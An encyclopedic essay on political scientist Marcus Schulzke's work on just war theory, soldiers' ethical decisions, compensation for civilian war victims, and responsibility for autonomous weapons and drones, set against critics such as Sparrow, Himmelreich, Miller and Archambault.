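# Marcus Schulzke: political scientist of military ethics and emerging technologies

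## Career and research on ethics in war

Marcus Schulzke is a political scientist who works on military ethics, international security and the technologies that armed forces use. He received his doctorate from the University at Albany in 2013 and then held a postdoctoral research fellowship at the University of Leeds, according to his *Author profile* on E-IR, an international relations website. He then became a lecturer in politics at the University of York, specialising in security studies and political theory, according to *Dr Marcus Schulzke*, a short profile from the British health charity Medact. By November 2018 he had left York and was an independent scholar, according to the author note in Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). His *Twenty-first century military innovation* (2022) surveys new weapons, new kinds of force and new strategies. The publisher's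 author note for that book lists no post, and there is no later public record of his career.

Schulzke has written about video games, military robots, drones and cyberattacks. He applies moral concepts from just war theory to the last three, and he worked out his own position on those concepts mainly by asking what ordinary soldiers face and what armies owe to the civilians they hurt.

### Just war theory

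Just war theory is the body of moral argument about when states may fight and how. Its rivals are pacifism, which rejects all war, and realism, which treats moral limits on war as useful conventions at best. The theory has two main parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers the resort to war, including whether a state has a just cause and the authority to fight. *Jus in bello* covers conduct within a war, and two of its rules matter most for Schulzke. The rule of discrimination allows soldiers to aim attacks at combatants but never at civilians. The rule of proportionality requires that the harm they expect to cause civilians not be excessive for the military gain.

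If a rifleman on the roof of an apartment block fires on a patrol, the principle of discrimination allows the patrol to shoot at him but not at the families on the floors below. Proportionality rules out an air strike that would bring down the whole block to kill one man, even if the pilot aimed only at him. A single shot that carries a small risk to someone at a window might pass both tests.

The example is easy because the rifleman is visibly a combatant. Schulzke's doctoral research was about counterinsurgency, meaning military operations against armed groups that live and hide among civilians, where soldiers often cannot tell who is a combatant.

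### How soldiers make moral decisions

Schulzke's dissertation, *Ethics in action*, supervised by the political scientist Victor Asal, compared the American and British armies and Israel's ground forces. He first assessed theories of applied ethics and how a soldier could use them in counterinsurgency. He then described each army's institutions and culture, and finally interviewed current and former soldiers from all three about the choices they made.

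Schulzke found that soldiers' ethical attitudes and ways of making decisions differed greatly between countries, and that each country's security situation strongly influenced them. Yet soldiers from all three armies tended to resolve dilemmas in similar ways when international law covered them, which he took as a sign that the law creates common standards across borders. Many of the hardest dilemmas came up outside combat, in dealings with local people and especially in attempts to tell insurgents from everyone else. He concluded that armies should give relations with civilians more weight in ethics training and tactics, and look for ways to reduce soldiers' uncertainty about who is a threat.

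The finding about international law is the most hopeful of the three, but interviews are the least reliable evidence for it. Soldiers know what the law requires and have good reason to describe their own conduct as lawful, so their accounts could agree as much because they know the right answer as because they behaved alike. This is less of a problem for the finding about civilians, since a soldier gains little by saying that a conversation in a village was harder to get right than a firefight.

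Schulzke returned to the comparison six years later in his book *Pursuing Moral Warfare*, adding the Royal Marines to the British side. Besides interviewing soldiers, he interviewed people responsible for ethics training, read training materials and veterans' published accounts, and sat in on US Army focus groups with serving soldiers. According to the abstract of Schulzke (2019), the soldiers he interviewed had deployed between 2000 and 2012, a period that includes the American and British wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The added material gives better evidence of what armies teach, but the evidence of what soldiers did is still largely their own accounts.

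The book concentrates on soldiers and non-commissioned officers. Most writing on morality in war deals with political and military leaders, which Schulzke thought was a mistake because choices made on the front line can change the course of events. *Briefly Noted* (2019), a short review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, summarizes the contrasts he found between militaries. The US Army relies on a rule-bound form of virtue ethics, in which right action flows from good character, and expects its professional volunteers to embody the army's values. The British approach is more minimal and pragmatic, and owes much to a counterinsurgency doctrine that was not written with ethics in mind. The Israel Defense Forces combine deontological thinking, which starts from duties that hold whatever the results, with consequentialist thinking, which judges acts by their results.

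These differences stem partly from how each country recruits. American and British soldiers can absorb ethical habits gradually by living inside the institution and learning its practices. Israel conscripts, and many of its soldiers serve only a few years, so its army has to teach ethics directly and formally. Schulzke did not rank the three systems. He concluded that no programme of military ethics can guarantee faultless conduct, but that small improvements can make a war less destructive and a counterinsurgency campaign more likely to succeed.

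Valerie Morkevičius of Colgate University reviewed the book for *Perspectives on Politics*. She treated it as a study of whether ethics training prepares soldiers for counterinsurgency, and found in it "rich food for thought" on both ethical and practical questions. Her opinion carries more weight than most of the four scholars' endorsements that Georgetown University Press prints beside it, because two of those scholars (Asal and David Rousseau) had sat on Schulzke's doctoral committee and a third, James Igoe Walsh, was his co-author.

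### Dilemmas without a right answer

Better training helps only if there is a right action to train soldiers to take. Soldiers have to obey the laws of war and their rules of engagement (the orders on when they may use force) while protecting themselves and completing a mission. In "Ethically insoluble dilemmas in war" (2013), Schulzke argued that some conflicts between these demands have no ethical solution, whereas scholars of military ethics generally write as though a soldier who reasons correctly can resolve any of them.

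Schulzke later referred back to this article when discussing two cases that help show what he meant. In one, a civilian carries a toy gun through a combat area. In the other, a driver tries to speed past a military checkpoint. The soldier has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot. At the checkpoint, he risks letting a bomb kill his comrades if he holds fire and killing an innocent, frightened family if he shoots.

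"Insoluble" may be the wrong word here. Philosophers usually reserve the term "moral dilemma" for cases in which every option would be wrong even for someone who knew all the facts, but the soldier at the checkpoint would know what to do if he knew who was in the car. This distinction matters less to him than to philosophers, since he can't find out in time. It also fits the dissertation's advice. If nobody can reason well enough in those few seconds, improvements have to be made beforehand, in how the army lays out and marks the checkpoint and warns approaching drivers.

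### What belligerents owe the civilians they harm

Schulzke's most developed work of moral philosophy is about what anyone owes civilians killed or wounded in war, however one judges the soldier who harmed them. He first made the argument in an article with Carroll, *Corrective Justice for the Civilian Victims of War* (2015), and then at full length in *Just War Theory and Civilian Casualties* (2017).

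The book examines why wars still kill civilians in great numbers even though governments and armies invoke just war theory more than ever and it shapes weapons, training and law. Some of these deaths occur because combatants break the rules, but American and British forces killed and wounded thousands of civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan despite real efforts to spare them. Schulzke puts part of the blame on the theory itself. It excuses accidental and incidental harm to civilians, and although it protects them before an attack, it gives individual victims no claim on anyone afterwards.

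His remedy is an argument about rights, and he builds it from premises that most just war theorists already hold.

Schulzke begins with the right to life, which he deliberately defines narrowly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg included a right to rescue from impending death, and Hugo Bedau went further by including the conditions for self-respect. Schulzke assumes only a right against injury, death and the loss of property that one needs to survive. If even this right produces a duty to help victims, critics cannot reject the conclusion by objecting that he defined the right too broadly.

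He then analyses the right using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms. It is a claim, so other people have a matching duty, here a duty to do no harm. It also includes an immunity, so only the holder can give the right up. Combatants give it up by taking part in the fighting, but civilians do not, so every combatant still has a duty not to harm them throughout the war.

The rest of the argument depends mostly on this immunity. Suppose a pilot bombs an arms depot, within the rules, and a fragment kills a woman in the next street. The pilot may have had an excellent reason, but that reason can only excuse the pilot from blame. It cannot cancel a right that belonged to her. Her right was still in force when the fragment hit her, so the attacking side failed in its duty.

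Schulzke argues that if an armed force faced no consequences for harming civilians, it could in practice waive their rights whenever it had a motive to do so, and their immunity would be meaningless. He concludes that a force that harms civilians must repair the damage as nearly as possible. He calls the original duty to do no harm "negative" and the duty of repair "positive". The positive duty does not depend on guilt, so a force that kills civilians by accident owes repair just as one that kills them on purpose does, although only the second deserves condemnation.

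Schulzke illustrates this with a careful driver who skids on invisible black ice and hits a pedestrian. He says nobody should punish the driver, but it would be fair for the driver to pay some or all of the cost of the injuries. Many readers will accept this as a moral judgement, but it is less reliable as a guide to the law, because ordinary negligence law makes people pay for carelessness, and this driver was not careless.

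Schulzke anticipates a version of that worry, that he ignores whether an attacker was negligent or reckless. He replies that war, unlike driving, is inherently dangerous, and that everyone who wages it knows civilians will almost certainly die. He therefore proposes strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays, whether or not they were at fault. The reply is a good one, but it makes the case for payment depend a good deal on the special danger of war, and less on the logic of rights alone than he suggests.

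He finds firmer support in the work of Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom just war theorists often cite for the opposite purpose. Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which means acting against it, from violating it, which means acting against it wrongly. In one of her cases, an aggressor drives a tank at you with a baby strapped to the front. You may destroy the tank even though this kills the baby, so you infringe the baby's right without violating it. Theorists of war have used the distinction to show that some civilian deaths are permissible, but have tended not to consider whether compensation is owed. Thomson wrote of someone who kills an innocent threat in self-defence, "I do owe compensation, for I take your life to save mine." Feinberg likewise held that a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard does no wrong but should still pay the owner for the window, food and furniture.

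Schulzke argues that the duty of repair falls on states and non-state armed groups, never on the individual soldier, because people fight wars collectively and the organisation decides on the strategy, issues the rules and supplies the means. The state pays for the damage even if the army punishes a soldier for misconduct.

He proposes two new principles of just war to put the duty into practice. The principle of restorative care requires a belligerent to treat the civilians it injures, aiming to restore the health they had before the attack, though it need not treat earlier conditions. The principle of recompense requires it to compensate civilians financially for deaths in the family, serious injuries and the destruction of essential property. Care takes priority wherever it is possible, so a rich state cannot pay people instead of treating wounds it could heal. Payment is for harms that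 medical care cannot remedy, such as a death, a ruined food store or a wound behind enemy lines that nobody treated in time.

American practice falls well short of this. The Foreign Claims Act lets foreigners seek damages from the United States, but not for injuries in combat. The government also makes condolence payments, which Schulzke criticises as too small, optional and poorly supervised. Bazargan-Forward (2026), in *Compensation and Necessity in War*, adds that the United States has presented these payments as expressions of sympathy that admit no responsibility. Bazargan-Forward also says that most civilians hit by American strikes on Mosul, on Raqqa and in north-west Pakistan received no payment, because there were few or no American ground troops nearby. Schulzke would let individual victims sue states for compensation in international courts.

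He allows two exceptions, for a state fighting a threat to its existence and for humanitarian intervention. In both, large numbers of civilians will die or be enslaved unless somebody fights for them, and the prospect of heavy payments might discourage a rescuer. Preventing harm takes priority over repairing it, so the duty of repair gives way. These exceptions fit poorly with the rest of the argument, since the hiker in the blizzard also had an urgent reason and still pays once the storm is over. It is hard to see why an intervening state should not also pay once the massacre has stopped, unless the expected payments would deter it from intervening, which will vary from state to state.

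The more serious objection comes from Saba Bazargan-Forward, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, who agrees with Schulzke that victims of permissible harm generally have a claim to compensation but disagrees about who should pay. In Bazargan-Forward's central case, an aggressor is about to shoot a defender, who saves herself by throwing a bomb that kills the aggressor and breaks a bystander's arm. Ideally, the aggressor would compensate the bystander, because the aggressor forced the defender to act. The defender becomes liable only because the aggressor is dead and nobody else can be made to pay, and because it would be unfair to leave the bystander to bear a harm that the defender shifted onto her.

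In war, the two views differ whenever a country under invasion shells its own occupied villages to drive the enemy out. Schulzke would have the army that fired the shells compensate the victims, whereas Bazargan-Forward would turn to the invader first. Thomson's tank example counts against Schulzke, because most people would say that the man who strapped the baby to the front owes more than the person he was trying to kill. Schulzke's argument establishes that a right has failed and that repair is due, but not that whoever fired must bear the whole cost when a third party made firing necessary. His rule is easier to apply, though, because each side in a war says that the other started it, and victims who had to wait for a ruling on that question might wait for decades.

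### Judging a war again after it has begun

Schulzke treats a state's duty to repair the harm done to victims as separate from whether the original strike was permissible. Bazargan-Forward argues that the two are connected, because a strike followed by compensation does less harm overall than the same strike without it. On this view, a state that could pay compensation but refuses has inflicted unnecessary harm, which makes the strike itself unjust.

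Schulzke had made a related argument about whole wars in his 2015 paper "The contingent morality of war". Most accounts of *jus ad bellum* apply its principles once, when a war begins, and leave what happens later to other rules. He called this the synchronic view and argued for a diachronic one, in which a war can be judged again as it goes on because the considerations that the principles weigh can change during the fighting.

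A state may go to war to expel an invader, for example, and then, once the invader has withdrawn, keep fighting to seize a province. On the synchronic view, the war was just at the start, so critics of its later course have to find fault with particular battles or the peace terms. On Schulzke's view, they can say directly that the state no longer has a just cause and should stop. A war begun for bad reasons can also gain a just cause if it becomes the only way to protect a population from massacre. That possibility carries a risk, because a government that started an unjust war has a strong incentive to claim a better cause partway through.

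## Military robots and responsibility for what they do

Schulzke describes soldiers as often frightened, tired and short of time when they decide whether to shoot. While still a doctoral student, he also asked whether machines might do better, and then who would be responsible for the deaths if they did worse.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The American Predator and Reaper drones that killed suspected terrorists in Afghanistan and Pakistan were not autonomous, because they could not fire without an operator's decision. Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, points out that engineers could make them autonomous, partly by adding facial recognition.

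Some weapons fall in between, because they can fire on their own but an operator can override them. Miller reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons that nobody can stop after activation. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which Heller (2023) quotes in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, also applies the word to weapons with an override. The difference matters because an operator who could have stopped an attack but let it go ahead clearly shares responsibility for it.

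Autonomous attacks on people were still mostly a future possibility when Schulzke began writing about them. Miller cites a 2021 United Nations report that a Kargu-2 drone tracked and attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 without human intervention.

### Robots in a just war

In *Robots as Weapons in Just Wars*, Schulzke (2011) used "robotic" to cover autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled weapons, including drones. He wanted scholars to settle the limits on such weapons before armies adopted them widely. He judged the weapons by the rules of discrimination and proportionality.

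Schulzke acknowledged that robots make mistakes, but argued that they are free from most of what impairs the battlefield judgement of the soldiers they would replace. He cited, among other research, a study of how partial sleep loss affects officers' moral reasoning. He concluded that robots can show as much restraint as human soldiers, and possibly more, and that armies can use them consistently with just war theory if they are programmed to fire only at the most clearly hostile targets.

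The point about impairments fits autonomous weapons better than drones, since a drone's operator can still be tired. The rule about hostile targets is more persuasive. The soldier at Schulzke's checkpoint has to guess whether the car is a threat because waiting may kill him. A robot alone at the checkpoint could wait until the car stopped or exploded, and the army would risk only equipment. The robot would lose this advantage if it had people to protect.

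Schulzke nevertheless advised against using robots in counterinsurgency, because they may alienate people in the contested area and escalate hostilities. His objection is mainly political, so it would still apply if better sensors kept robots from ever shooting the wrong person. The advice also fits his dissertation's emphasis on relations with civilians. Robert Sparrow of Monash University, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, later reached a similar conclusion in *Robots and respect*, where he judged their use against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He accepted that the objections he had reviewed up to that point did not show such weapons to be inherently incapable of distinguishing legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

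Recent writers are less confident than Schulzke was that programmers can write the rule he wanted. Miller argues that machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence and have to rely on physical stand-ins for them. For example, a programmer might tell a weapon to shoot only at armed bipeds in light-blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. According to Miller, there is no known reliable match between such stand-ins and the moral categories, despite strenuous efforts to find one. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, adds that a system trained in cities may flag behaviour that is ordinary in the countryside as hostile.

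Neither point settles how these weapons compare with soldiers, who also misread villages. An army can count how often a weapon hits civilians without deciding whether the machine understands what a civilian is. A bigger problem for Schulzke is that his conclusion depends on the rules the army gives the weapon, because a machine free of fear and fatigue will apply a loose rule as consistently as a strict one. Miller writes that Israeli forces in Gaza seem to use AI targeting systems under an extremely permissive reading of proportionality, which puts tens of civilians at extreme risk for a single target.

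### Sparrow's argument

The 2011 article left open who is responsible for a robot's mistakes. Sparrow (2007) had already argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody could be held responsible for them, and that this alone makes it unethical to deploy autonomous weapons with sophisticated artificial intelligence.

Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone is morally and legally responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. Courts also need someone to prosecute, or the rules of war will lose their force. Sparrow allows for the occasional accident that is nobody's fault, but his condition rules out weapons that by their nature typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with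 anti-personnel mines.

He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

The programmers are the most obvious people to blame, and Sparrow agrees that they are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

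The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, just as an officer does when ordering long-range artillery to fire. Sparrow thinks this comparison works only while "autonomous" means "somewhat unpredictable". Armies want these weapons because the weapons can choose their own targets. The more they really do so, the less the officer's orders determine what happens, and the less fair it is to punish the officer for it.

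The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in that way would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone the dangers of combat. He concludes that deploying such weapons wrongs either the people they kill or the officer who takes the blame.

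Keeping a human operator in charge would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow expects armies to give this up eventually, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can attack the communications link.

Philosophers call the situation he describes a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines it by three conditions: an agent that can act but cannot bear moral responsibility does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

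Sparrow's argument applies only to weapons with an intermediate degree of autonomy. A weapon with less is just an inaccurate gun, for which its user is responsible, while one autonomous enough to be a moral person can answer for itself. Sparrow compares the weapons in between to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them and who are too young to bear the blame.

### Schulzke's reply

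Sparrow looks for one person who can be held responsible and rejects each candidate in turn. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, returns the question to the military chain of command. According to his abstract, the hierarchy distributes responsibility between decision-makers at different levels and constrains autonomy. If armies employ autonomous weapons as agents within that system, the weapons' creators and their civilian and military superiors can bear responsibility for what the weapons do.

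The abstract gives only the conclusion and its main ground, so the steps between them are partly reconstructed here. Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for the act. Armies do not assume this, because they also hold officers responsible for how they trained, equipped and directed a human soldier, who is far more autonomous than any robot of 2013. *Warbot Ethics*, a 2017 essay in The Strategy Bridge, lists existing limits on a soldier's freedom in combat: rules of engagement, the laws of war, military regulations and command guidance. Superiors wrote or approved most of these. If they would also write the limits on a machine, its autonomy does not free them from responsibility for its actions.

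Schieman says in *The Soldier's Share* that, on Sparrow's strict account of autonomy, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with those who direct them. This point underlies Schulzke's argument, though Schieman does not cite him.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a soldier who commits a crime shares responsibility with superiors, and a machine cannot. Schulzke's argument therefore depends on the people around the machine bearing enough responsibility on their own.

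### One strike, level by level

Himmelreich's main example is a milder version of Sparrow's. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone finds a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, wrongly classes them as legitimate targets and bombs them. Himmelreich uses the case to ask only about the commander's responsibility, but it can also illustrate how Schulzke's distribution of responsibility might work.

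The engineers decided what would count as a legitimate target and how to train the drone to recognise one. Soldiers surrender in most wars, so the engineers could foresee that the drone would encounter soldiers with raised hands or a white flag. They could have tested it on such scenes from the air, in smoke and in poor light. If they did not, they were negligent, and even Sparrow would hold them responsible. If they tested it and reported that it often failed to recognise surrenders, the responsibility falls mainly on the people who accepted the drone anyway.

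Those people are the civilian leaders and senior officers who decided how reliable the drone had to be and what it could attack. They might know nothing about this column, but they would have the test results. They could have refused the weapon, required a human to approve any attack on people, or limited the drone to targets that cannot surrender, such as incoming missiles.

The commander who launched the drone chose the region, the time and the order. She could not predict which vehicles or soldiers it would find. She might well have known that enemy units nearby were close to surrendering, and she could then have kept the drone on the ground or sent a crewed aircraft. Her share of the responsibility grows with how much her intelligence officers had told her that morning.

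Suppose everyone did this work properly. The drone missed fewer surrenders than human pilots did, its limits were sensible, and the commander had no sign that anyone was about to surrender. Nobody seems to deserve blame for the deaths. But a human pilot who made the same honest mistake might not deserve blame either, so this problem is not unique to drones. The pilot would be able to give victims' families an explanation, and so can the people who approved and launched the drone.

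Sparrow's original case is harder for Schulzke. In it, the machine kills prisoners because it has calculated that they are a burden, which would be murder if a human pilot did it. People in the hierarchy may have been careless or reckless in trusting the machine, and distributed responsibility lets the prisoners' families hold them responsible for failing to prevent the killing. But unless one of them wanted the prisoners dead, none is as guilty as the pilot would be. Whether this leaves a moral gap depends on whether a machine without moral agency can commit murder.

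### What a commander controls

Sparrow argues against blaming the commander because the commander lacks control, and Himmelreich responds by examining what the commander does control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time therefore controls whether the compound is bombed.

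The commander of the patrolling drone does not control whether it bombs this column, because in a slightly different situation the same order might have led it to attack another target or none. But she does control a broader outcome, in which the drone is on patrol and may bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and argues that control over it gives her the control that responsibility requires. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

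Unlike the killer, the drone's commander did not want a death, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue. A commander knowingly sends rangers on a risky mission to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander may have done nothing wrong but still has to answer for the decision. The drone's commander also cannot claim that a mistake was unforeseeable, since everyone knows that both people and machines sometimes misidentify targets.

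This is a good answer to the claim that commanders lack control, but Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the deaths, and Himmelreich makes the commander responsible only for taking the risk that led to them. The difference hardly matters if the launch was reckless, but it matters more if the risk was tiny and reasonable. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be before it no longer counts, and what changes when a complex organisation makes the decision, which is where Schulzke's account begins. Himmelreich lists Schulzke among those who think responsibility might be shared.

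### Command responsibility

Schieman fills part of a gap in the argument about control by drawing on how armies already judge officers. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they ordered, or that they should have prevented or punished. He uses the precedent of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed after the Second World War for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman takes from the case the standard that commanders answer for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

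His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had needed a waiver to enlist Green because of his criminal record. Green told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had also told his battalion commander. Schieman argues that the officers who kept him on duty were to blame even though Green was fully guilty himself. People do not share a fixed amount of blame, so removing the guilty soldier does not reduce his superiors' blame.

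For weapons, Schieman infers that commanders must restrict a machine to settings where they can reasonably expect it to behave acceptably. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can fire without human approval, but the navy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range. At longer distances the system recommends targets and a person decides. Sparrow would say this is too much to expect of officers when a complex machine surprises them. Schieman accepts that the burden may be unfair but thinks command has always involved such burdens.

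Blame is easier to assign in the Green case than in the ones that worry Sparrow, because Green's superiors had so many warnings. A commander has no comparable warnings about a weapon that passes every test and then does something terrible. Following Schieman's advice to underestimate what machines can do makes such surprises rarer, but it does not settle who is to blame when one occurs.

Legal responsibility is also hard to assign. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a machine cannot form criminal intent, and that the time between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system did. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers commanders who "should have known", but the paper still concludes that command responsibility deepens the lack of accountability. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University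 of Technology, is more optimistic about the time lag. He argues that setting limits on operations and targets before launch can keep responsibility clear even when nobody supervises the attack.

States are easier to hold accountable than officers. *Democratic Accountability* notes that international law attributes the conduct of a state's armed forces to the state, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. This fits Schulzke's later argument for a duty of repair, under which a family can make a claim even if no wrongdoer has been identified.

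### Sharing responsibility without losing it

The more people share responsibility, the easier it is for each of them to blame the others. Filler, writing for an American defence institute, describes how this could happen with AI. One group feeds in data, another builds the classifier, the system produces a confidence score, and an officer approves the recommendation. Each person can feel like a technician contributing to a process rather than someone who chose to kill.

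Filler still favours a distributed model much like Schulzke's. Developers answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws and institutions around it. He attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He would have an army deploy a system only after it can show which people answer for what, with records that trace each lethal outcome to a human authorisation. This improves on a general principle of shared responsibility because an investigator can check a list of names made beforehand, whereas a list made after a disaster is likely to favour the people who write it.

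Miller offers another way to keep responsibility from being diluted. He argues that people who act together towards a shared end are each individually responsible for the result, jointly with the others. His example is an ordinary drone strike on a man planting a bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for the killing itself, not just a share of it. Miller adds that armies can close some responsibility gaps by redesigning institutional roles to create new responsibilities.

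The account works best for a small crew who know what they are doing together. It is less clear that an engineer who trained a classifier years earlier shares an end with the officer who launches the weapon. Miller does assign designers and manufacturers a share of the responsibility if they knew that the weapon's unpredictability could cause unjust harm.

Miller also disagrees with Schulzke about the machine's place in the hierarchy. Schulzke would employ autonomous weapons as agents within the chain of command, whereas Miller says that machines should never be combatants, because that role carries moral rights and duties. He would therefore prohibit weapons that nobody can override and, under strict conditions, permit some that an operator can override. He does not think that even a complete account of who is responsible would be enough to justify using a weapon.

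### Whether armies would hold anyone to account

All these proposals rely on armies to investigate themselves. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an Islamic State attack on troops, but admitted in September that it had been a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior generals recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed.

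The Kabul case was originally an objection to a different proposal, under which designers and officers would knowingly accept responsibility in advance for an autonomous weapon's unpredictable actions. Applying it to Schulzke is an inference, but a natural one. People operated the drone remotely and made the decisions under a working chain of command, yet nobody was punished. An army that decides nobody committed an offence in such a strike is unlikely to be stricter when software has chosen the target.

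This weakens Schulzke's solution by the standard Sparrow set, since relatives gain little from a theory that names responsible officers if the officers' own superiors decide whether they face any consequences. It does not refute Schulzke, who argued that superiors *can* bear responsibility and did not predict that armies would enforce it. The lack of punishment also does not prove that someone deserved it. Independent investigators would help, but strict enforcement could lead officers to leave an autonomous weapon unused even when it would have saved civilians, if they expect punishment for a launch that goes wrong and none for holding back.

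## Drones, military virtue and public support for force

Drones film what they attack, which gives outside investigators a good deal of evidence. In *The Morality of Drone Warfare and the Politics of Regulation*, Schulzke (2017) proposes, among other things, that independent reviewers examine this footage. His main claim is that most existing armed drones are morally defensible and could help armies follow just war principles more closely, but that this depends on governments regulating them well.

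### The case for regulated drones

Schulzke judges drones by the whole range of actions they make easier or harder, rather than as good or bad in themselves. He thinks this range is better for drones than for the alternatives, mainly because the operator is safe. Someone who is not in danger never has to shoot in self-defence, so commanders can impose stricter rules of engagement, and restraint risks only equipment. Drones also make it easier to identify targets before attacking. These advantages help with discrimination and proportionality. On the resort to war, Schulzke finds that drones help states satisfy the principles of proportionality and last resort, but that their effect on the other principles varies too much between conflicts to generalise.

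Critics have blamed drones for targeted killings, mechanical failures, arms races, the sharing of technology between armies and civilian industry, and the way screens separate people from the wars they fight. Schulzke considers these worries plausible but exaggerated. For example, the United States also kills suspected terrorists with special forces, crewed aircraft and cruise missiles, so banning drones would not end targeted killing.

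Schulzke does not think the objections justify prohibiting drones, but he bases rules on their valid points. He argues that governments should report casualties honestly and tell citizens enough about drone operations to judge them. They should also keep military operations separate from law enforcement and make clear which legal standards apply. Armies should clarify their chains of command and tighten their targeting procedures. Schulzke would judge each autonomous drone design separately, allowing limited trials of those that might improve compliance with just war principles and banning those without adequate safeguards.

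The American strikes in Pakistan that Walsh and Schulzke recount support the idea that rules matter as much as machines. Before 2008, the United States struck there only when it had located a named militant leader. In early 2008 it began to allow "signature strikes" on groups of armed men who behaved like militants. The number of strikes rose from four in 2007 to 34 in 2008 and 119 in 2010. One American official complained about colleagues who assumed that all the dead were militants: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." The number of strikes fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. The United States tightened its procedures only in early 2012, so the new procedures can explain only part of the decline. The episode also shows how easily a government can loosen the rules on which Schulzke's case depends.

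### Archambault's criticism

Archambault (2020), in *A Good Guy with a Drone*, objects that the moral advantages Schulzke lists are hypothetical, because he says little about how states have used drones. Archambault cites research that found civilian deaths in a high proportion of targeted killings by drone, higher than with other weapons. A clear picture of a village does not guarantee that the viewer understands what is happening there. Archambault adds that many operators watch over allied troops, and concern for those troops can distort the operators' judgement even though the operators themselves are safe.

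This last point most weakens the argument about self-defence. Walsh and Schulzke mention a former operator, Matt Martin, who used a Predator to hunt mortar crews that were shelling American airbases in Iraq. An operator in that position who waits to be certain of a target may let people on the base die. Strict rules do much less harm when the target is a man alone in a compound who threatens nobody that day.

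Archambault objects more broadly that Schulzke judges drones separately from the war in which they are used. On this view, a government that sends drones instead of ground troops has already chosen to put its own soldiers' safety first, however carefully the operators aim. Judging whether a killing is proportionate also requires considering what it achieves. If targeted killings do nothing to defeat the enemy, they have no military benefit to weigh against the civilian deaths, however few.

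Archambault takes Schulzke to believe that weapons are morally neutral, but Schulzke says explicitly that drones are not, because they direct their users' actions in morally significant ways. This makes another of Archambault's objections harder to dismiss, because if drones steer people towards some actions, one of those could be going to war. Schulzke argues in the book that stronger norms against aggression and more transparency can contain this danger, but that relies on governments giving up secrecy that benefits them. He also suggests that without drones the United States might have chosen a more destructive strategy, though nobody can test this.

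### Rules in place of trained character

Schulzke argued for one of the book's proposals, on how armies teach ethics, in "Rethinking Military Virtue Ethics in an Age of Unmanned Weapons" (2016). Most armies combine several ethical theories but rely mainly on Aristotelian virtue ethics. Recruits imitate admired soldiers and practise good conduct until it becomes habit. This suits battle because a soldier under fire has little time to find the right rule and work out how it applies. Olsthoorn, in *Ethics for Drone Operators*, adds that rules often have little effect when nobody is watching, and that good character may stop a soldier from obeying a criminal order.

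Schulzke argues that uncrewed weapons undermine the institutions and culture that give these virtues their meaning. Armies have traditionally treated courage in the face of death as central to being a good soldier, but an operator thousands of miles from the fighting does not need it. This changes both the soldier's role and the profession that is supposed to supply role models. An army could redefine courage as moral courage, such as the willingness to contradict a superior. According to Olsthoorn, Schulzke rejected this mainly because the virtues that would suit drone warfare differ so much from the ones armies now teach.

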